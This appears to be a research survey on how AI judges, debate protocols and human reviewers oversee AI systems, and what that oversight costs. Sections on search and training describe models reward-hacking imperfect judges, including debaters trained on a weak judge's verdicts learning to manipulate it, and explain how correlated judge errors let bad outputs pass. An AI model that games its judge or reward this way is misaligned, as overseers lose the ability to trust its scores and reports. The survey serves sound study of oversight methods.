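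Even a judge that agrees with people 90 per cent of the time can score one model 10 points too high and another 10 points too low, so it ranks models reliably only if they are more than 20 points apart. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) measured agreement by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. Pairs of people averaged 0.801, and several AI judges matched this closely or slightly exceeded it. The judge in the first row of the table also has a kappa of 0.8. In the third row its kappa is 0.44, although it makes just as many mistakes, so a human-like kappa on one model's outputs may not carry over to a better model.

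In tests by Dorner and colleagues with models from 2024 and earlier, the saving was usually well below the limit. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the saving exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It grew when the judge gave probabilities instead of verdicts, but stayed below a factor of two for models about as good as the judge or better.

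A judge that makes fewer mistakes than the model can save more human judgements. If it makes a fraction f of the model's mistakes, the limit rises to 2/f, which is 20 for a judge that makes a tenth as many. Such judges are plausible where checking a task is much easier than doing it, or where there are enough data to train a specialised judge. Another way around the limit is to make assumptions about the judge. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's rates of correct and false acceptance into the estimate. How well this works depends on how accurately those rates are known, and they can differ between evaluated models.

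### Which cases should go to people?

People can also learn more from each label by choosing more of the outputs that the AI judge is likely to get wrong. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that an output's chance of getting a human label should be proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error, up to a cut-off above which people label everything. Suppose the judge errs on 1 per cent of easy programs and 19 per cent of hard ones, and there are equal numbers of both. A hard program should then go to a person √19, or about 4.4, times as often as an easy one. To keep the average correct, each difference between the human and AI judgements on a hard program counts 1/4.4 as much as one on an easy program. People can then label 28 per cent fewer programs than if every program had the same chance of being chosen, and the correction is just as precise.

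In one experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues estimated how often users would prefer GPT-4's answers to Claude 2.1's. The expensive rater was also an AI, Gemini 1.5 Flash, whose judgement was the majority of ten verdicts. The cheap rater was a small model trained to predict these verdicts on other comparisons. For a typical error of 5 percentage points, routing took about 40 per cent of the budget that the expensive rater alone would have needed. This reduced the budget by more than a factor of two, but the cheap rater had specialised training, one of the exceptions that Dorner and colleagues name.

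A second experiment used real human labels for answers to factual questions. Combining the two raters again gave better estimates, but routing did little better than random sampling. Good routing depends on predicting where the judge is likely to be wrong, and the judge's estimates of its own uncertainty were poor. With perfect knowledge of the judge's errors, the gains would often have been much larger. A developer with no data from a similar task also has to buy some human labels, 200 in this experiment, to work out the routing rule.

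An estimate of this kind stays unbiased only if every output has some chance of going to a person. Other systems, such as Trust-or-Escalate (discussed in Kohli, 2026, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*), accept the judge's confident verdicts and send only doubtful cases to people. These systems save more work, but people never see the judge's confident mistakes. Dorner and colleagues point out that this can also distort comparisons if the judge is unsure about one model's outputs more often than another's.

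Developers can also save on human labels without relying on an AI judge. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) considers a developer who wants to be sure that an updated model is no worse than the old one. If both versions give the same answer to a question, they get the same score, so nobody has to label it. If they agree on 950 of 1,000 questions, at most 50 need human labels. An AI judge can suggest which of the 50 look most suspicious, as long as each keeps a minimum chance of being selected for labelling. The result then stays valid even if the judge is bad, although a bad judge wastes money. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the idea to rankings, where earlier human verdicts help determine which two models people compare next.

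### Judges that make the same mistakes

Instead of paying a person, a developer could ask several AI judges and take a vote. As with a vote among people, this works well only if they make different mistakes. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of r, the number of independent judges that would give as much information is

k/(1 + (k − 1)r).

Kohli had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, using 1,000 items that 100 people had each labelled. The models' errors were correlated (r = 0.39), so the nine judges were worth 2.2 independent ones, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 1/r, or 2.6. All nine were wrong about the same 51 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item. When the models were unanimous, they were right 91 per cent of the time. The panel was at best about as accurate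 as its best member, and better voting rules closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the panel and independent judges. Many items divided people too, so some shared errors may be defensible readings.

Newer, more accurate AI judges still tend to make the same errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers. The models were right 92 per cent of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they provided only as much information as 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges built from smaller models were equivalent to 3.75 independent judges, although they were right only 63 per cent of the time. Mixing strong and weak judges gave the most independent information, but the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for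 the three strong judges alone.

Developers who overlook shared errors can also draw false conclusions from a vote. In up to 28 per cent of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, one system looked significantly better only if the researchers counted ten votes on the same example as ten separate pieces of evidence.

The judge may also share misconceptions with the model it evaluates, and it will then accept wrong answers that it should catch. Kim and colleagues studied over 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues report that *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that capable models make more similar mistakes,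 and that judges favour models similar to themselves.

Passing doubtful cases from a cheap AI judge to an expensive one doesn't help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of AI judge and found that they tended to be wrong on the same cases. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) proposes a correction that uses several AI judges and no human labels. It requires the judges' errors to be independent after accounting for features such as the difficulty of the case. Where this is doubtful, the paper recommends methods that use human labels.

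### Searching for an output that passes

In all these estimates, the judge does not influence which outputs it sees. This changes when a system generates many candidates and keeps one that the judge accepts.

Suppose an AI judge wrongly accepts 1 per cent of bad outputs, and the system can't solve the task, so all of its candidates are bad. If the system generates 300 candidates and their chances of passing are independent, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95 per cent. The user then receives a bad output, even though the judge was right about nearly all of the candidates. An earlier comparison with human labels would not have revealed this problem, because it measured the judge's errors on ordinary outputs, not on those selected because the judge accepted them.

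A judge that rejects half of all good outputs but never accepts a bad one doubles the length of the search, but the result is still good. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) shows that false acceptances, by contrast, limit the quality of the result however long the search. If one output in 1,000 is good, and the judge accepts every good output and 1 per cent of bad ones, it accepts about 11 per 1,000, of which one is good. An accepted output therefore has about a 9 per cent chance of being good, and generating more candidates does not change that.

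The judge can still save a lot of human work if a person makes the final decision on the outputs it accepts. In this example, the person has to check about 11 outputs to find a good one, instead of 1,000. At the earlier prices, that costs about $110 for the person and $10 for the judge, compared with $10,000 for the person alone. The factor-of-two limit doesn't apply here because it concerns estimating a model's average score, not finding a good output.

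More judges make a search safer only if they have different weaknesses. If three judges each accept 1 per cent of bad outputs independently, one bad output in a million passes all three, and the chance that at least one of 300 bad outputs passes is 0.03 per cent. But if half of the outputs that fool one judge fool all three, that chance is 78 per cent. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains that averaging over judges suppresses only the errors specific to individual judges. It also reports a proof that correlations between pairs of judges don't determine how often all of them are wrong at once.

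### Training against a judge

Training pushes this further than a search does, because the system learns which outputs the judge accepts and produces more of them. Developers often train a language model with a reward model, an AI judge trained to predict human preferences. Over-optimisation occurs when the reward keeps rising while the quality people care about stops improving or falls. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) summarises research by Leo Gao and his co-authors, who found that the gap between reward and quality grows predictably with the amount of optimisation.

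*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) tested AI judges on short programming problems, where running the programs shows whether they work. The judges supplied the reward for training a model with about 8 billion parameters. With a judge of 4 billion parameters, the reward rose, but the programs' test results peaked early and then declined. With a judge of 30 billion parameters, the model reached a test score of 0.869, close to the 0.884 it reached when the tests supplied the reward. There was only one run per judge, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

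*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports a similar experiment on explanations, in which software could score exactly whether a model gave the right reasons for a decision. Training on the exact score for 150 steps raised it from 0.731 to an average of 0.871. When a deliberately weakened judge provided the training score instead, that score reached 0.940, but the exact score fell to 0.667. Someone who saw only the judge's score would have thought the second model was better.

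Some safeguards need no further human judgements. Software tests can replace the judge where they cover what matters. Shortening the search from 300 candidates to five lowers the chance that a bad one passes from 95 to 5 per cent. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, reports that combining several reward models reduces over-optimisation but does not remove it. It also reports that false acceptances generally harm training more than false rejections, which is a reason to prefer strict judges.

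Other safeguards depend on new verdicts about the system's current outputs. Developers can slow over-optimisation by retraining the reward model on updated human feedback, although each round brings a smaller gain. They also need evidence from outside the judge to decide when to stop training, since the judge's score may still be rising when they should stop. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes a test for over-optimisation in searches, to be used as an audit before release. This test also requires independent verification of the true results.

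The sample for such an audit can be small. If people check 59 randomly chosen accepted outputs and find no fault, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 5 per cent of accepted outputs are bad. At $10 per check, this costs $590, whether the AI judge has scored a thousand outputs or a billion. The sample would probably miss a fault as rare as the needle in Nayebi's lower bound. The result also applies only to the version of the system that produced the outputs, so people have to draw a new sample after each round of training.

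## What do experiments with weaker judges, human reviewers and AI teams show?

A judge can be weaker than the system it judges because it hasn't seen the evidence, can't follow it, or doesn't have time to go through it. Only the lack of time is a difference in cost. Experiments on debate have mostly withheld evidence or used less skilled judges, so their results bear on cost only indirectly.

### Judges who can't see the evidence

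In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had strong language models debate questions about texts that the weaker judges could not read. Debate helped the judges, and more so when the debaters were more persuasive. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) also used mathematics, coding and logic tasks, where the judge saw everything the debaters saw. On these tasks, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

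In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) infer that part of the earlier gain came from debaters passing on the hidden text rather than from better checking. A person who has the text but little time is better off than a judge without access, because she can open it at the disputed page.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured how the results of debates depend on the ability of the judge and the debaters. It rated each model by its score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. A model that leads by 400 points should win about ten of every eleven comparisons. The debates covered 20 questions from each of four datasets, and the judge could not see the source article. On three of the datasets, more capable judges were right more often, while more capable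 debaters were no better at misleading them. On the fourth, the ability of the judge and the debaters made little difference.

The same paper calculates what a chain of overseers could achieve. A trusted system oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still, so people would only have to oversee the first. Suppose an overseer has a 700-point lead in the oversight game against a system of equal general ability, and loses one point of that lead for each point by which the other system is more capable. If the system that needs oversight is 1,000 points more capable, a single overseer trails it by 300 points and succeeds 15 per cent of the time. With one intermediate system halfway between them, each overseer leads by 200 points and succeeds 76 per cent of the time, so both succeed 58 per cent of the time. The best chain has six steps and succeeds 76 per cent of the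 time. If the overseer has no advantage at equal ability, though, extra steps only add chances to fail.

For real models, Engels and colleagues estimate that the best chain would succeed 51.7 per cent of the time in debate across a gap of 400 points. Tossing a coin between two answers would succeed 50 per cent of the time. In the paper's three other games, which include finding a hidden flaw in code, the estimates lie between 9 and 14 per cent. All four estimates are extrapolations, because the models in the experiments spanned only 274 points, from 1,103 to 1,377. The models also date from early 2025 or before, so the estimates are weak evidence about current systems.

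### Judges with less skill

Elasky and colleagues let the judge see the whole task. One model, the proposer, solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for its solution. A critic then agreed or disagreed, with reasons. A weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The baseline was consultancy, in which the proposer argued alone. The researchers used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles whose correct verdicts they knew.

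Their score averages how well the judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. If 70 of 100 solutions are correct, a judge that approves everything is right 70 per cent of the time but scores only 41 points.

| Task | Debater / judge | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from debate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 74% | 65% | +14.0 |
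| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 68% | 59% | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 65% | 52% | −0.2 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 63% | 13% | +14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 61% | 29% | +15.7 |

The gap in solving ability doesn't explain which pairs gained. In programming, the pair with the narrowest gap gained 14 points (7 with a simpler prompt), while the pair with the widest gained nothing. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked what the critic said. For example, if a critic claims that a program crashes on an empty list, the judge can trace the program on that input. In the two pairs without a real gain, judges tended to treat the objection as one more opinion instead of checking it. The critics in those pairs were also no better than the judges at spotting wrong solutions,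 so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Five pairs is also a small sample.

Most of the gain came from the judge rejecting more wrong solutions. In the three successful pairs, the share of wrong solutions it approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while it rejected about as many correct ones as before. This suits training, where approving a wrong solution does more harm than rejecting a correct one.

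A single critique gave almost all of the benefit, and rebuttals added nothing measurable. Elasky and colleagues count this as a saving in computation, and it would also save a human judge reading time.

In the protocol from *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models work through their disagreement step by step, instead of debating, before a judge decides. This did 6.3 per cent better than debate on average with the weakest judges, but about 3 per cent worse with stronger ones. The paper suggests that weak judges find it easier to check a consensus than to referee an argument. The comparison relies on one pair of models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, because a second pair showed no significant differences between judges. As in refereed delegation, the protocol does not examine mistakes that both models share.

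Debaters may learn to exploit a weak judge if its verdicts serve as their reward. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises two training experiments from 2026. In one, training on a weaker judge's verdicts improved the debaters' mathematics but also taught them to manipulate the judge. In the other, training by debate led to less reward hacking than ordinary training on AI feedback. Weak labels can also be more useful than their accuracy suggests, since strong models sometimes outperform the labels they learn from, a result known as weak-to-strong generalisation.

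### When people judge the debate

Carro and colleagues ran five experiments of their own with 507 people in total, about 100 in each. The debates were about scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as mirror life. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters. Each debater spoke three times, using at most 100 words each time, so a judge had no more than 600 words to read, which takes two or three minutes.

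Participants chose between two statements before and after the debate. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the participants started with a false belief about the general topic.

| Condition | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy, one judge | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, group with weighted votes | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Two or three minutes of reading improved people's judgement by 16 points, while listening to a single expert didn't help. But a single judge was right only 58% of the time after a debate, 8 points better than guessing. If a developer used such verdicts as training data, about two in five labels would be wrong. Groups did better, but each verdict took several people's time.

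Some participants read a debate about one claim and then answered a question about a related claim. Their accuracy rose from 51 to 58 per cent. Carro and colleagues say that the benefit transfers, but they report a p-value of 1.0 for this difference, so the difference is not evidence of transfer.

AI judges gave mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79 per cent, which could be chance. The contrast in the paper's title partly reflects different starting points, because a judge who is already right 85 per cent of the time has less to gain than one who is right 41 per cent. The models also knew more about these topics than the human participants did, so although they were weaker than the debater, they were missing much less information.

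### Why do reviewers miss silent defects?

A person who reviews an AI agent's work alone has no opponent to point out errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that made the automatic tests fail, and in two it had a silent defect, which the tests missed. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants could read and edit the code, try their own examples and question the agent.

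They fixed 28 (39 per cent) of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome. The table shows the tasks at each stage of a successful check.

| Stage | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Agent's code contained a silent defect | 71 |
| Participant did more than run the required tests | 65 |
| Participant examined a specific risk in the requirements | 40 |
| The check produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| Participant recognised the defect | 30 |
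| Participant fixed it | 26 |

The two remaining fixes came without a targeted check. Nearly everyone did some extra checking, so laziness explains little of the failure. The largest drop-off came between the second and third stages, where people reran the example they already had or asked the agent to "check" its own code.

One task was to add up a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or carefully testing a cancelled charge might not reveal this error. A test with one charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. That test takes seconds to run, but the reviewer has to realise that refunds could be the problem. If a debate opponent had pointed out the refund, she would not have had to think of it herself.

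In 34 of the 43 cases where participants missed a defect, they rated their confidence in their solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was almost the same when they caught the defect. A check that can't expose a defect always passes, and the person who ran it sees the pass as evidence. One participant said that after the test cases and the automatic tests passed, "I assumed the solution was correct". By contrast, Carro and colleagues found that after debates, very confident judges were right more often. Those judges' confidence may have been more informative because they had heard the case against each answer, but the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

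Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful than their ratings of how sure they were. They said they had been more thorough on tasks where they spent more time than they usually did, and they rated their thoroughness 4.1 when they caught a defect, compared with 3.5 when they missed it.

Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Five more minutes would not necessarily have caught the missed defects, since people who find a defect also need time to repair it. Practice with feedback makes review more effective without making it longer. In the second half of the study, after participants had seen their results from the first half, they fixed 51 per cent of the silent defects, up from 28 per cent. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but more of their checks hit the right spot, and they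 read the results better.

A visible failure also seemed to make people more alert for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with failed tests, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure is weak evidence because it comes from only six people.

The average of 39 per cent depends heavily on the defects the researchers planted. Detection ranged from 8 per cent on one task to 75 per cent on another, and from 17 per cent among beginners to 57 per cent among advanced programmers. The tasks were short, and some participants said they would have taken more care if more had been at stake. But if reviewers in a company did no better, their reviews could cost more than they save. In the earlier example, a reviewer who catches 39 per cent of faults saves an average of $78, less than the $100 her time costs.

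### When code arrives faster than reviews

Few laboratory studies can show what happens when reviewers' workload doubles. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within a year. The measure of output was the number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before the company merges them. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

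Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the monthly average rose from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests, or 2.09 times the baseline. AI doesn't explain all of the increase. He and colleagues compared developers before and after they started using AI and removed changes that affected everyone in the same month, which gave a main estimate of 1.46 times. The company also had many new code repositories and unlimited budgets for AI tools, so most companies would probably gain less.

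Because the number of developers grew as well, the total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times the baseline. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its baseline, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent. The share with automated review rose from 19 to 84 per cent.

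The next table applies these shares to a starting volume of 100 pull requests. The figures are rough because the starting shares and the starting volume may not refer to exactly the same months.

| | Start | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| With any human review | 89 | 211 |
| With a comment from a human reviewer | 39 | 65 |
| Without human review | 11 | 99 |

People therefore reviewed more code than before. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many as before without a comment. Pull requests that no person reviewed became nine times as common. When the researchers compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those with an AI label were as likely to get a human review as the others and took about 20 per cent longer from first review to merge, so reviewers were not singling out AI code for lighter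 review.

The rates that companies usually watch barely moved. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91 per cent at the start to 85 per cent at the end, and the share that undid an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, authors were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. These figures are evidence against a sudden increase in changes so bad that someone had to revert them.

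The merge and revert rates are much weaker evidence that reviews remained as good as before. The merge rate measures how many changes the company let through, and it had begun to approve some automatically. A revert requires someone to notice a problem and to undo the change instead of patching it. Suppose 1 per cent of all changes contain a silent defect, human reviewers catch 39 per cent of the defects in the changes they review, and one missed defect in ten leads to a revert. If the share of changes with human review falls from 89 to 68 per cent, reverts caused by these defects rise from 0.065 to 0.073 per cent of all changes, which is too small a rise to notice in a chart. But because the number of changes has tripled, three and a half times as many defects get through each month. This example leaves out automated review, which may catch some of them. He and colleagues also had no data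 on incidents or on how hard the code had become to maintain.

Other organisations show the same tendency less clearly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) compares pull requests in public AI repositories from 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests without traces of AI, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with traces. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the data by contributor, so it may come from a few very active people. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people wrote with AI help in open-source projects received no explicit review before contributors closed them.

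### When a shorter message costs the recipient more

Two AI systems can face unequal costs when they talk to each other, even if neither is slow. AI providers charge by the token, and each provider's software splits text into tokens differently. In *Protocol Compression Changes Which Party Pays*, Lee (2026) studied what happens when agents from two organisations replace English with a shorter notation. Earlier research had counted the savings for a single payer, but in Lee's study each organisation pays its own provider, so it can refuse a notation that lowers the total bill while raising its own.

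Agreeing on a notation takes messages too, and an agent that breaks the agreed format causes repairs. If the agreement costs a party C tokens, the notation saves it s tokens per message, and a share p of messages needs a repair that costs r tokens, that party breaks even after

C/(s − pr)

messages. Suppose the agreement costs each party 2,000 tokens, and one message in ten needs a repair that costs 300. A party that saves 100 tokens per message has a net saving of 70 and breaks even after 29 messages. A party that saves only 25 loses 5 tokens on every message and never breaks even, however long the exchange.

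Lee compared 198 English messages with their compressed versions across six providers. Anthropic's software needed 5.6 per cent more tokens for the compressed versions than for the English, while DeepSeek's needed 9.5 per cent fewer. Compression reversed which provider used fewer tokens in two pairings, Anthropic with Google and Alibaba with Mistral. An earlier test with other messages had narrowly missed the threshold Lee registered in advance. He reports that failure, and he registered a new measure before collecting the 198 pairs.

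In the second part, two agents bargained over a purchase with five open issues. The main comparison used small models from OpenAI and Google with reasoning switched off. When the agents first had to agree on a notation, they did so in 121 of 135 dialogues, but they closed the deal in only 9, and in 106 one of them walked away. Walking away was correct in a third of the cases, which were built to have no acceptable deal. But the agents also missed possible deals in 78 per cent of cases, compared with 51 per cent when they bargained in English.

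These dialogues cost 52 per cent as much as the English ones, mostly because they ended early, after 10.8 turns on average instead of 17.6, and usually without a deal. Lee calculates that it would take 20 to 70 turns to recover the cost of agreeing on a notation, longer than any of the English dialogues lasted. A measure of interaction cost alone would have ranked the notation as the better protocol.

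How the savings were split between the parties also depended on the models. With the OpenAI and Google models, both sides' bills fell by about half. With small models from Anthropic and Alibaba, one side paid a fifth less and the other saved nothing. When Lee assumed that providers discounted text they had already processed, and that 90 per cent of the earlier conversation qualified, one side paid a third less and the other paid 7 per cent more.

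### Three agents and one bomb

Aaronson's and Nayebi's parties know from the start what each message means. Li, An and Du (2026), in *SANZARU*, tested teams of AI agents that have to work out what messages mean. Three agents must defuse a bomb in a text-based game. One sees the bomb but can't hear. Another has the manual but can communicate only with hand symbols. The third can cut the wires but can't see, so it can't read the symbols. The agent with the manual has to use hand symbols to give the answer to the agent that can see, which then tells the third agent which wire to cut.

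Teams of three copies of the same model played 1,512 games and defused 49 per cent of the bombs. Across the seven models tested, the success rate ranged from 20 per cent for Qwen-3.8-Flash to 86 per cent for Gemini-3.8-Flash. The ranking isn't a fair measure of the models' abilities, because the researchers switched off extended reasoning for some of them to save money. Qwen reached 60 per cent when it could reason at unlimited length.

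A more informative comparison tested GPT-5.6-Luna alone and as a team. A single agent with all the information and the wire cutters solved 90 per cent of the puzzles, while a team of three copies solved 41 per cent of the same puzzles. The gap was widest when the safe wire depended on a light that changed colour every round, since an answer could be out of date by the time it arrived. On the standard puzzles of this type, the single agent succeeded every time and the team succeeded 28 per cent of the time. The single agent did no better than the team on standard puzzles that required remembering an earlier sequence of flashes.

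Li and colleagues attribute about 60 per cent of the 771 lost games to communication failures. Some teams never gave the symbols a meaning. In others, a symbol meant one thing to the sender and another to the recipient, or an agent told a fact to the wrong teammate. Agents also kept trying channels their teammates could not use, such as speaking to the one that couldn't hear. General advice on communicating did not help GPT-5.6-Luna.

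The agents differed in what they could see, say and do, but not in the resources they used to send a message. The only limited resource was the number of rounds, which was capped at 8 to 24. Some teams had a working code but lost because sending each answer took too many rounds, so a correct protocol can still require more communication than the parties can manage.

### Changing only the price

None of these experiments varied the judge's cost while keeping accuracy and information the same. Dissanayake and colleagues let participants decide how long to spend on each task. At He's company, the load on reviewers rose along with the size of the changes and the use of automated review. Overman and Bayati changed the cost of overseeing in the Oversight Game, but they also changed other training settings and used a simulated overseer.

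A time limit would not isolate the effect either, because people in a hurry also make more mistakes. Charging judges a fee for each passage they open would come closer. The same people could judge the same debates with the same documents available, paying either ten cents or a dollar per passage from a fixed budget. If debate lets judges rely on a few well-chosen passages, raising the fee should lower their accuracy less than it lowers the accuracy of people who review the documents without debaters.
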